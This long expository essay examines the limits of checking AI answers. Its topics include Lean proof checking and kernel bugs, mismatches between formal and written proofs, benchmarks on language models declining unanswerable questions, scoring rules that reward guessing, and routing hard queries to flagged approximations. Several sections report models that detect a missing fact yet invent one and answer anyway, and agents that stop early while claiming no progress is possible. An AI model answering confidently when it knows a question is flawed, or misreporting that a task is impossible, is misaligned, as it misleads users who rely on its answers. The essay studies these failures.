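A check can fail because it takes too much computation, because the checker makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote the answer, or because the checker lacks a fact that the answer depends on. These problems have different remedies.

When the difficulty is computational, a second model checking the answer faces the same computation. Training can increase the share of cases a checker gets right, as it presumably has for program termination, but it can't produce an exact checker for an undecidable class of questions. Developers often check something easier instead. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) trained models to work through a program step by step and predict its output. A model wrote several programs for a competition problem, predicted what each would print on the sample inputs,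 and submitted the one that seemed to pass the most tests. This raised accuracy by up to 5.5 percentage points, slightly less than running the programs did. Either way, the check usually covers only one to four inputs, and a program that passes may still fail on others.

Another checker should help most with shared mistakes. Asking the same model to start again is no substitute for one. When Jin and colleagues had their models answer the medical questions again without seeing the earlier wrong answer, 79% of the new answers repeated the error or were compatible with it, and only about 8% were correct.

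A second model helps check answers only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first model's. Song cites a 2025 analysis of more than 350 language models, in which two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on one leaderboard. Two models picking wrong answers at random from four options would agree a third of the time. In that analysis, larger and more accurate models made more similar errors, which may limit how much checking by a second model improves as models get better.

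A more specific question can also stop the repetition. Jin and colleagues had the model produce a rival answer, identify a visible detail that would distinguish it from the original, and look for that detail without seeing either answer. Averaged over the five sets of questions, this raised balanced accuracy from 55.5% to 61.2%, still only modestly above the 50% expected from random guessing.

Training a model to check more carefully won't supply a missing fact, and neither will adding a second model that lacks the same fact. Someone has to look the fact up or measure it. Jin and colleagues tested the effect of supplying the fact by asking models to judge claims about whether a marked box in an image was left or right of the centre, or above or below it. The models gave correct verdicts in 48% of attempts without help, 57% when given the coordinate that settles the question, and 44% when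 given the other coordinate, which is true but irrelevant.

Giving the models the relevant fact helped, but they still failed in 43% of attempts, even though the fact almost gave them the answer. A few of these failures were unreadable outputs, and the rest were mistakes in a trivial comparison, much like GPT-4's errors in graph colouring. Better training can make such mistakes rarer, but for a check this simple it is easier to use a program, which would have got all 400 right.

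## Does a formal proof checker remove the limit?

A proof assistant such as Lean checks a proof mechanically, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. The limit remains, though, because a checker can't supply a proof where none exists. A checked proof also certifies only a formal statement, not the accompanying paper in ordinary language.

### Checking and searching

About a century ago, David Hilbert defined a formal proof as a list of statements. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives a version in which each statement A is either an axiom or follows from two earlier statements, B and "B implies A". For each statement that isn't an axiom, a checking program searches the earlier lines for such a pair. Checking a 1,000-line proof takes at most a few hundred million comparisons, which a computer can do in seconds.

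Finding a proof is much harder than checking one. With an alphabet of 100 symbols, there are $10^{2000}$ texts of 1,000 symbols, and a blind search might have to go through most of them. Language models search far more selectively, but if a statement is neither provable nor refutable, any search for a proof or refutation runs forever unless something stops it.

As with halting, no program can compute, for every statement, how long a search must run to find a proof or refutation if one exists. A model paired with Lean, like the earlier checker C, can therefore return "proved" or "refuted" with a certificate, but it has to return "not settled" when its budget runs out.

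### A statement, a proof and the check

Take the statement that 0 + n = n for every whole number n. Lean defines addition by two rules, a + 0 = a and a + (b + 1) = (a + b) + 1. The first rule covers a zero on the right, but here the zero is on the left, so the statement needs a proof:

```
theorem zero_plus : ∀ n : Nat, 0 + n = n
  | 0     => rfl
  | n + 1 => congrArg Nat.succ (zero_plus n)
```

The first line is the statement, where "∀ n : Nat" means "for every whole number n". The second line proves it for 0. Here `rfl` stands for the claim that both sides are the same once computed, and Lean confirms this by using the first rule to turn 0 + 0 into 0.

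The third line proves the statement for n + 1 from the statement for n. `zero_plus n` is the fact that 0 + n = n, and `congrArg Nat.succ` adds one to both sides, which gives (0 + n) + 1 = n + 1. The goal is 0 + (n + 1) = n + 1. Lean uses the second rule to turn the left side of the goal into (0 + n) + 1. This matches the equation above, so Lean accepts the proof.

If the third line were also just `rfl`, Lean would reject it. The second rule would still give (0 + n) + 1, but neither rule simplifies 0 + n when n is unknown. The statement would still be true even though this proof of it failed.

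### Valid proofs that Lean may reject

*Beyond Theorem Proving* (2025) describes three kinds of equality in Lean. Two expressions are *syntactically* equal if they are written the same way, apart from spacing. They are *definitionally* equal if fixed rules of computation turn one into the other, as with 0 + (n + 1) and (0 + n) + 1. They are *propositionally* equal if somebody can prove them equal, as with 0 + n and n. Lean has to check definitional equality without help from the proof, and in theory this is undecidable.

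The problem arises because Lean may unfold recursive functions while computing. Lean accepts only recursion that provably ends, but the proof can rest on a false assumption, such as that counting up from 0 always ends. Under that assumption, we can define a function that checks whether a machine M has halted within 0 steps, 1 step, 2 steps and so on, and returns 0 once it has. The rules of computation reduce a call to this function to 0 if and only if M halts, so a checker that recognised every definitional equality would solve the halting problem.

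Lean treats a statement as a type and its proof as a value of that type, so Lean users call proof checking "type checking". One user writes in the Zulip Chat Archive, a record of the Lean community's discussions, that type checking is undecidable "for the 'wrong' reasons". That seems fair, since the undecidability comes from a technicality about recursion and has little to do with how hard the mathematics is.

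Lean uses a procedure that recognises many definitional equalities but not all of them. For example, it may confirm that a equals b and that b equals c, yet fail to confirm that a equals c. Writing b into the proof as an intermediate step fixes this. In an exchange between van Doorn and Buzzard (2019), Floris van Doorn explains that adding a bit more information is always enough to get a valid proof accepted, and reports never having needed to do so. The procedure's incompleteness therefore doesn't make it unsound, and any valid proof can serve as a certificate if it is written in enough detail.

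The Lean Kernel Arena's *sonanoda* page lists test results for an experimental checker that behaves this way. It rejected all 49 invalid tests but accepted only 100 of the 102 valid ones. Lean's own procedure may have improved. On December 3, Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) reported that the newest test build seems to have closed the gap between a, b and c.

### Bugs in the checker

In Lean, a fairly small program called the *kernel* does the final check. Mistakes in the kernel matter, but as ammkrn explains in *Type Checking in Lean 4*, mistakes in the software that searches for proofs don't, because the kernel checks whatever the search produces.

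On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that Lean's kernel accepted. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, traces this to a missing check in the kernel. The bug let the kernel accept a proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows. The developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the report. But the false proof had also passed nanoda, a separately written checker, because Kumar used a week-old copy of that checker with an unrelated bug.

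Paulson (2026) writes in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knows of no case where an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. De Moura still considers a second checker worthwhile, because the false proof needed two different bugs at once and nanoda's developers had already fixed the one in their checker.

A stronger remedy is to prove that the checker itself is sound. Since October, Lean has shipped with con-leche, a checker that Anthropic's Claude wrote under close supervision by Joachim Breitner. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that con-leche comes with a formal proof that everything it accepts holds in a model built from set theory. The proof assumes that this set theory is consistent, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem makes some such assumption unavoidable.

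The official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, but a bug in the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could still cause errors. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts how the Lean community used con-leche in November on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Ordinary proofs about Lean have been less reliable. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) demoted several of Carneiro's earlier theorems about Lean's logic to conjectures after an error was found in one of the lemmas. Lean's consistency wasn't in doubt, because another proof of it avoids the faulty lemma.

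### What the check certifies

Suppose now that the kernel works perfectly. Someone still has to compare the formal statement with the claim that people care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, gives this example:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

A Lean statement that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3 looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and no proof of it will pass. A mistake that makes the statement trivially true is worse. If the condition n < 3 were accidentally added, no n could meet both conditions, and Lean would accept a one-line proof.

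An expert can spot such mistakes in a single line, but some statements rest on thousands of lines of definitions. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. About 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine what the theorem's formal statement means, and Xena's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the checker accepted the proof, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

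OpenAI's October release of 722 manuscripts is a larger test. About 45% came with Lean code, but none of the three that OpenAI withdrew did. According to Retraction Watch, a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two used a construction that depended on that argument.

This fits the view that formal proofs keep errors out, but it is weak evidence. All three withdrawals stem from one mistake, and 55% of the manuscripts had no code, so a single mistake placed at random would more likely than not fall in one of those.

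Even when a paper comes with Lean code, Lean may not have checked its main result. Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper.

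Artificial Wasteland's web page *The Footprint Moved* lists the questions Xena recommends asking about any Lean code and applies them to the site's own 26 Lean files. The questions are whether the formal statement matches the written one, whether the code compiles, whether it uses only the stated axioms, and whether a second kernel accepts it. Six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the site's pages went beyond what the files prove.

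### When a wrong proof becomes a right one

Even if the statements match, the formal proof may differ from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, start with a school-level example. (Bastounis is also the first author of the 2024 paper on the consistent reasoning paradox.) The theorem is that

$$p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$$

is never negative when x ≥ −1. The written proof claims that p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)² and that both factors are nonnegative. Both claims are wrong. At x = 0 the product is −1 while p(0) is 1, and x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), from which the theorem follows at once.

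When given the faulty proof and asked for the same argument in Lean, ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra, returned a proof with the correct factorisation. Lean correctly accepted it, since the theorem is true. But a user would be wrong to take this as confirmation of the original argument.

When a model revises its Lean code until the code passes, the final proof may not follow the model's original argument. Lean checks only whether the code proves the theorem, so nothing in the process compares the new argument with the original. If the original argument is wrong, the model can succeed only by departing from it.

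The same thing can happen in research. OpenAI published a paper proving that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time, along with Lean code for the result. Bastounis and colleagues compared the two. Lemma 8.6 of the paper concerns smooth functions F on a two-dimensional torus (a square whose opposite edges are joined) with average value zero. Let N be the derivative in a certain fixed direction, so that $N^{-1}F$ is the zero-average function whose derivative in that direction is F. The paper's bound is

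$$\|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le C_m\,\|F\|_{C^{m+4}},$$

where $\|F\|_{C^m}$ is the largest size reached by F or any of its derivatives up to order m. The closest result in the Lean code has m + 5 in place of m + 4. That is a weaker bound, since it requires control over one more derivative of F.

The paper's argument writes F as a sum of waves with frequencies k:

1. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the wave with frequency k has a size of at most a constant times $(1+|k|)^{-(m+4)}$.
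2. Undoing N multiplies that wave by at most a constant times $1+|k|$.
3. Taking m derivatives multiplies it by at most a constant times $(1+|k|)^m$.
4. What remains is of order $(1+|k|)^{-3}$, and in two dimensions these terms have a finite sum.

The Lean proof requires one more derivative and gets a bound with a power of −4, whose sum is also finite. This weaker bound was enough for the formal proof because F has derivatives of every order. The paper's reasoning looks right, so the lemma is probably true as written, but the Lean code doesn't certify it.

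Their second example is a bound on a term involving pressure. The Lean version of the bound contains a quantity that the paper's version doesn't, and its proof uses different inequalities.

Bastounis and colleagues don't dispute the formal theorem or claim that the written proof is wrong. Despite the mismatches, a reader who only wants to know whether solutions can break down can rely on the Lean proof, but someone who wants to use Lemma 8.6 in another paper has to check the lemma by hand.

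Software can help with that comparison too. GPT-6 Astra found the difference between four and five derivatives in under three and a half minutes, but the prompt had already pointed it to the right lemma, Lemma 8.6.

### Is faithful translation harder than the halting problem?

Bastounis and colleagues also claim that faithful translation into a formal language is harder than the halting problem. Their example is a textbook that lists polynomials $p_0, p_1, p_2, \dots$ with whole-number coefficients. For a particular e, the author defines $n_e$ as the least n for which

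$$p_e(n, x_1, \dots, x_k) = 0$$

has no solution in whole numbers $x_1, \dots, x_k$. The author then sets $r_e = 1/(n_e+1)$ and remarks that $(r_e+1)^2 = r_e^2 + 2r_e + 1$.

The equation is trivial if $r_e$ exists. But if the polynomial equation has a solution for every n, there is no $n_e$ and the remark refers to nothing. Bastounis and colleagues argue that a faithful translator should then refuse to translate the remark.

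To see how hard it is to tell whether $n_e$ exists, take any program P. Matiyasevich's 1970 theorem gives a polynomial equation that has a solution for a given n exactly if P halts on input n. So $n_e$ exists exactly if the equation has no solution for some n, that is, if P runs forever on some input. With a perfect halting tester, we could try the inputs one by one and eventually find such an input if there was one. But if P halts on every input, the search would never end. No other method can provably always work either, even with the halting tester, once the polynomials have at least nine unknowns besides n.

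Lean doesn't catch a careless translation here. By convention, its library defines the least element of an empty set of whole numbers as 0. The equation $x_1 + x_2 - n = 0$ always has the solution (n, 0), so $n_e$ doesn't exist for this polynomial, but Lean still accepts a translation in which $n_e$ is 0 and $r_e$ is 1.

Longer definitions that alternate "there is" and "for every" are harder still. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that faithful translation is "harder than any computational problem", by which they mean any problem that a program can solve by taking some fixed number of limits. (The "I don't know" function from the consistent reasoning paradox takes one.)

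The theorem assumes that the translator always returns either a faithful translation or the verdict that none is possible. It does not apply to a translator that may also return "I don't know", such as one that translates only passages whose terms it can prove are well defined. Bastounis and colleagues call the design of trustworthy translators a major open problem, and their theorem does not rule out this kind of solution.

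The result also depends on counting the remark as untranslatable when $n_e$ doesn't exist. A translator could instead write out the hidden assumption: "there is a least such n, and for r = 1/(n + 1) the equation holds." On one natural reading this is what the author meant, and the translator can write it without knowing whether $n_e$ exists. If $n_e$ doesn't exist, the formal statement is false and the checker will reject any attempted proof. The undecidable question then falls to whoever looks for a proof.

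Most mathematical writing doesn't raise the problem. An author who defines "the least n such that" something holds normally explains why such an n exists, and a translator can translate that explanation too. Like the earlier theorems, this one concerns the worst case, so we can't infer from it how often a translator errs on the texts people write.

The evidence on whether AI models can translate mathematics into Lean faithfully is mixed. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. It had relied mainly on other AI models to check that the translations were faithful. Bastounis and colleagues quote several Lean users who looked at the results. Meta counted 56% of the target statements in one book as formalised, but one of these users, Jack McCarthy, couldn't find any without a fatal error. Human readers found the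 errors quickly, so undecidability doesn't explain why Meta's checks missed them.

*How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) welcomes large-scale translation into Lean but warns that a careless effort would probably do lasting damage. On a smaller scale, *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes using AI to verify the author's own research papers in Lean and links to instructions for other mathematicians. Authors have an advantage in checking their own papers because they know what their theorems are meant to claim, and they can check the formal statement against that meaning without reading the formal proof.

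## Do language models decline when a question has no answer?

Language models often fail to decline when a question has no answer. In tests from 2025 and 2026, they answered many questions that left out a necessary fact or offered only wrong options, even when the prompt allowed them to abstain. Some kinds of training make this worse and others better. But nearly all the tests use questions with a defect in the wording, and hardly any use questions that are hard in the way halting questions are.

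### Reasons not to answer

There are at least five reasons why a model might fail to answer a query, and each calls for a different reply.

| Reason | Example | Useful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | The vet prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kg. How much should I give my dog? | Ask for the dog's weight |
| False premise | When did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize? | Einstein won only one |
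| A fact the model lacks | When is a certain stranger's birthday? | "I don't know", or look it up |
| Open problem | Does Antihydra halt? | Nobody has proved it either way so far |
| Axioms too weak | Does the 215-state machine halt? | Not if ZF is consistent, but ZF can't prove this |

No amount of computation will produce the dog's weight, but whether Antihydra halts has a definite answer, and a longer search might find it. A model also has no reason to abstain just because a question belongs to an undecidable class, since some questions in that class are easy, such as whether a program that prints "hello" and ends will halt.

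### Questions with something missing

The dog question comes from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 unanswerable ones. Some of these lack context, have an unclear intent or rest on a false premise. Others ask for opinions, for news from after the model's training, or for answers nobody knows. Kirichenko and colleagues made mathematics and science problems unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question.

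A reply counted as abstaining if it said "I don't know", expressed uncertainty, asked for clarification or pointed out a flaw in the question. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, classified the replies, and its labels matched human labels on 88% of a sample.

The share of unanswerable questions on which models abstained ranged from nearly all, on a set of well-known unknowns, to almost none, on a set of medical questions. Models did best on questions whose answer nobody knows. One plausible reason is that training text often includes statements that a famous question is unsolved, but none that a particular dog's weight is missing from a question. Size made almost no difference to how well Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters abstained.

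Training models to reason at length made them abstain 24% less on average, but this figure comes from only two pairs of models, each a reasoning model and the ordinary model it was built from. The reasoning models often invented the missing facts. Their chains of thought expressed more uncertainty than their final answers did. Giving one of the models a larger reasoning budget raised its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

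Ravikumar describes a similar result from a 2026 study by Yin and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning for reasoning made models more likely to call tools that weren't available. This happened even when the models were trained only on school mathematics problems, without tools.

### Exam questions without a right option

The models in *AbstentionBench*, such as GPT-4o and o1, are now old. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, tested newer models on 500 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a collection based on US medical licensing exams. They removed the correct option from half of the questions and told the models to choose the best answer or abstain if no option was appropriate. In a second prompt, they added that a model must abstain unless highly confident that one option was clearly correct. The table shows how often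 each model still picked an option when the correct one was gone.

| Model | Basic prompt | Stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 42% |
| Grok 3 | 75% | 29% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 65% |

The results were similar on 490 questions from African medical schools. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest rate on both sets even though it did well on the software verification tasks described earlier, so a model can be accurate and still be bad at abstaining. The stricter prompt lowered most models' accuracy on the intact questions by only about one percentage point, but it lowered accuracy more for Grok 3, which improved the most.

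These percentages may slightly overstate the problem. Exam questions often ask for the best of several treatments, and when the best one is removed from the options, the second best may still be a defensible answer.

Handler and colleagues also used 861 health conversations in which the right response was sometimes to ask for more information. When a question lacked context but contained no sign of danger, the models gave a direct answer in 73% to 96% of cases. For example, when one patient described recurring hand tremors with almost no other details, Grok 3 replied with a long list of possible causes. When a question suggested an emergency, the models failed to urge enough caution in 5% to 36% of cases. GPT-5.4 was the judge for the main results in this part, and it also had the lowest overall failure rate of the five models. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, mostly agreed with it.

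### Does the model detect the flaw and answer anyway?

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, argue that reasoning models often answer questions they recognize as unanswerable. They gave five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters competition mathematics problems that had been made unanswerable, for example by deleting a key condition. The prompt told the models to write "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. The weakest model, based on Llama, did so on 17% of the problems, and the best, Qwen3-14B, on 54%.

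The model failed either by making up the missing information, such as a $9.99 handling charge, or by repeating the same lines of reasoning until it ran out of tokens. One problem was to evaluate an expression containing ⊗, an undefined symbol. The model wrote several times that the problem might lack information, but each time it went back to guessing what ⊗ could mean.

Liu and colleagues then interrupted the failed attempts at several points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the circular attempts, the model could correctly abstain. They also asked it to explain why the problem was unanswerable, and it often gave the right reason. Neither result is conclusive, because repeated interruptions give the model many chances to write "I don't know", and asking why a problem is unanswerable reveals that it is.

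Their other evidence comes from *probes*, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. By the end of the model's reasoning, most probes could distinguish answerable from unanswerable problems with over 80% accuracy. So the activations contain information about whether a problem is answerable, though this doesn't prove that the model uses it.

Liu and colleagues built a system that monitors a model's activations and steers the model towards abstaining when they indicate a flawed problem. This raised the abstention rate from 17% to 61% for the weakest model and from 54% to 78% for the strongest. Accuracy on answerable problems changed by at most 2.5 percentage points.

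A probe can also score well by detecting a question's topic rather than whether it has an answer. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, trained probes on a popular set of answerable and unanswerable questions and got AUROC scores of 0.97 to 0.99, where 0.5 is chance. But a classifier given only which words each question contained reached 0.87, because the unanswerable questions were about different topics. On real questions from an internet forum, some of which rest on a false premise, the word-based classifier scored 0.59 and the probes about 0.7.

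On the forum questions, the models' confidence in their answers was almost useless for detecting false premises, with scores of 0.49 to 0.58. A system that abstains when confidence is low would miss most false premises, since the models answered flawed questions as fluently as sound ones. Asking the model directly whether the premise was true worked slightly better, with scores of up to 0.67. When told to check premises before answering, the model also challenged 57% of the sound questions. When Wagner gave that instruction only for questions the probe had flagged, the share of justified challenges tripled.

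### How scoring rewards guessing

Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess that is right with probability p earns p points on average, so guessing never scores worse on average than abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that such scoring is a main reason models still make things up after training meant to stop it. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

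Kalai and colleagues trace models' original tendency to guess back to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate text. Some facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the researchers expect a model that has completed only this stage to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

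As a remedy, they propose telling the model in each question how errors count. The instructions name a confidence target t, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. A target of 50% means a penalty of 1 point, and 90% means 9. (For 75% the paper gives a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.) The software verification contest already penalises errors in this way, with a target of 16/17 for "terminates".

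Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) keep this proposal in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of the argument. They now call such tests "open rubric" evaluations. They want existing benchmarks to adopt the rule because separate hallucination tests rarely appear on the leaderboards that developers compete on.

Ravikumar proposes counting correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, then subtracting a penalty for each wrong answer. To show the effect, Ravikumar rescored published results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, for eight models from 2024. Here are the results for four of those models and for a program that always abstains.

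| Model | Abstained | Correct | Wrong | Score at 1 point per error | Score at 2 points per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 9.2% | 42.7% | 48.1% | −5.4 | −53.5 |
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 38.2% | 60.8% | −22.6 | −83.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.0% | 28.9% | 36.1% | −7.2 | −43.3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 75.3% | 5.1% | 19.6% | −14.5 | −34.1 |
| Always abstain | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4o had the second-highest accuracy of the eight models, but deducting one point per error drops it to sixth place, behind Claude 3 Haiku, which attempted only a quarter of the questions. The program that always abstains beats every model, because each model got more than half of the questions it attempted wrong. Newer models don't necessarily do much better. Ravikumar cites a 2025 index with the same penalty, on which only three of 36 models scored above zero.

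A leaderboard that ranks a useless program first would be a poor guide to choosing a model. Ravikumar therefore suggests publishing scores for a range of penalties, along with how often each model abstains and how well calibrated it is. Readers could then pick the penalty that reflects how serious a mistake would be for them. The rescoring uses answers the models had already given, so it can't show how they would behave if the question stated the penalty, as Kalai and colleagues recommend.

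Ravikumar accepts the objection that training has already made models abstain better without any change to the benchmarks, but expects the gains to be limited while leaderboards still reward guessing. The proposal covers only questions with short, definite answers. Nobody has worked out how to score abstaining in a long report or a conversation, where a model's confidence can vary from one sentence to the next.

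### Training that rewards abstaining

Guessing raises a model's expected score when wrong answers carry no penalty, but whether this explains how models behave depends on how developers train them. Kirichenko and colleagues found some evidence that it does in Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released the intermediate versions. Training on example answers and then on comparisons between better and worse answers mostly increased abstaining, except on questions with missing context. The final stage, which rewarded answers that a program could verify as correct, reduced abstaining.

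A reward can also count abstaining as correct when the question is flawed. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, tried this on four small models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They had noticed that reasoning models usually mention the missing information within the first quarter of their chain of thought, then carry on anyway. So they added a penalty for carrying on. If the chain of thought has n sentences and first mentions missing information in sentence k, the reward is

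$$r = 0.5 + 0.5\,a - 0.5\,\frac{n-k}{n},$$

where a is 1 for a correct answer or a justified abstention and 0 otherwise. A model that notices the gap in sentence 10 and abstains at once gets 1. If it abstains only after 40 sentences, it gets 0.625. In principle a model could also raise its reward by waiting longer before mentioning the gap, but the trained models mostly just stopped sooner.

The trained models abstained more often on unanswerable questions, though the paper gives the average gain as 14.7% in one place and 17.5 percentage points in another. Their chains of thought were 44% shorter, and their accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 3 points.

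The title gives shorter reasoning too much credit. Tsvilodub and colleagues also trained models with a reward only for correct answers and justified abstentions. These models also abstained better, though their reasoning on unanswerable questions was only about 7% shorter. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from rewarding justified abstention, as one would expect from Kalai and colleagues' argument. A third reward, which simply penalised length, also improved abstention but lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 9 points.

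It isn't clear how far these gains carry over to other questions. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, and they came from the same two benchmarks as the test questions. The prompt also warned the models that information might be missing.

For comparison, Tsvilodub and colleagues gave 24 of the questions to people recruited online. The 83 participants who passed an attention check could usually tell which questions were answerable, and they spent about as long on the unanswerable questions as on the answerable ones. Before the extra training, all the reasoning models abstained less reliably than the participants did.

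### Open problems and undecidable questions

Stopping early makes sense when a number is missing, because further thought won't supply it, but it can be a mistake when the answer exists and is hard to find. Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *OpenFrontiers*, gave seven AI agents 40 mathematics problems that mathematicians or AI systems had solved only in 2026. The agents had no access to the published solutions. Each had three hours per problem, but those based on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two GPT-6 models typically gave up within about four minutes.

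In a second set of runs, when an agent stopped early, the software told it how much time was left and made it continue. Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved four problems instead of none, and GPT-6.1-sol solved seven instead of two. Some of the improvement could be luck, since GLM-5.3 went from two to none. Still, the agents had apparently stopped working on several problems they were able to solve. In most of its other extended runs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept repeating that no progress was possible.

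Yao and colleagues count only formal proofs that two separate checkers accept. This prevents lucky guesses from scoring, but an agent also gets no credit for correctly reporting that a problem is still open. Their benchmark contains 90 open problems, so it could also test whether agents report this accurately.

*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tests models on 492 unproved conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, again by asking for proofs in Lean. Adamczewski warns in a footnote that a conjecture might be impossible to prove or disprove from Lean's axioms, in which case no model could succeed. Nobody knows whether this is true of any of the 492.

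A related skill is distinguishing between failing to find something and showing that it doesn't exist. For example, a name missing from a guest list shows that the person wasn't invited only if the list is complete. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) tested three models on this kind of reasoning. With a simple prompt, all three were more prone to answer "no" when the evidence was incomplete than to answer "unknown" when it was complete. Encouraging them to abstain reduced the first error but increased the second. The million-step tester makes the first error when it returns "doesn't halt" because it has run out of time.

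Very few tests use undecidable questions. The study of C programs let models answer "unknown", but the correct answer for every program was already known. No published benchmark seems to test whether a model can recognise that a statement can be neither proved nor disproved from given axioms.

Such a benchmark would be hard to build because somebody has to label the statements correctly, and no program can list exactly the statements that ZFC leaves unsettled. With such a list, we could decide whether ZFC proves any given statement by searching for a proof, a refutation and an entry on the list at the same time, but that problem is undecidable.

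Unsettled statements don't have to look difficult either. *Undecidability in Relevant Logic* (2026) considers whether a formula follows from the few simple axioms and rules of a certain logic. If ZFC proves nothing false about these questions, it leaves infinitely many of them unsettled, as with halting, and the correct answer to each of those is "no". A model that answered "no" would be right but couldn't prove it in ZFC.

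A test could still use statements already proved independent, such as the one about Shiraishi's grid of quantum particles. Test designers would have to disguise them, for instance by rewriting the 215-state machine as an ordinary program, because a model may remember that a famous example is independent. They would also have to accept more than one answer as correct. "Not settled" is right for a model that relies only on ZF, but "never halts, if ZF is consistent" is also right and gives the user more information.

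## How could a system route hard queries to a flagged approximation?

A system that can't settle a question can still return something more useful than "I don't know", as long as it labels the result. A *flagged approximation* is an estimate, bound or best guess with a label saying that the exact question was not settled, and why. One design that ends in such labels handles a query in three steps:

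1. Translate the query into a formal question, and test whether its form belongs to a class with a known exact method. If it does, run that method and return the answer.
2. Otherwise, search within a budget for an answer with a certificate. Check the certificate with a separate program, and return the answer if it passes.
3. If the budget runs out, return an approximation. Its label gives the reason, the method tried and the expected error.

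Suppose someone asks whether stamps of 4 and 7 cents can make up every amount from 18 cents upwards. This is arithmetic without multiplication, so Presburger's method settles it in step 1. If the system has no exact method for the loop that subtracts a growing y from x, a search in step 2 can still find the pair (−y, x), which proves that the loop ends. The Goldbach program gets through both steps unsettled, and the system might then return this:

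> This question is not settled. A ten-minute search on December 5, 2026 found no proof. The program does not stop for any n up to 4 × 10¹⁸, and the best guess is that it never stops. The error rate for guesses of this kind is unknown.

As with any budget a program can compute, ten minutes will be too short for some questions that a longer search would settle.

### Why the first test looks at form

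Suppose the exact method runs a program and reports its result, and step 1 should let through every program that finishes. Deciding which programs finish is the halting problem, so the router would have to solve the problem it was meant to avoid. By Rice's theorem, other tests of what a program computes are also undecidable.

A test of the program's text avoids this difficulty. For example, the router can accept programs that have no recursion and whose only loops are `for` loops with a number of passes fixed before the loop starts. Every such program finishes, and a simple scan of the code can confirm the pattern. The test rejects many programs with `while` loops that would also finish. Those programs move on to step 2, which takes longer but doesn't cause a wrong answer.

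The routing decision has to depend on the whole question, not just the program. If all the loops are bounded, an exact method can answer "what does this return on input 7?", but no exact method can answer "does this ever return 0?" for every such program. Programs like the earlier `u` need only a bounded loop, and each returns 0 on some input exactly when the machine it simulates halts. Exact methods also need their own time limit, since some, including Presburger's, can be impractically slow.

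*LLM2Cert* (2026), a system in which language models write certificates, chooses checking software based on the form of each condition that needs a proof. A program summarises whether the condition uses only polynomials, whether it contains functions such as sine, and whether its variables are bounded. A language model, instructed not to attempt the proof, then uses this summary to choose either Lean or an automatic solver. A poor choice wastes time, but the chosen checker still has to accept the condition.

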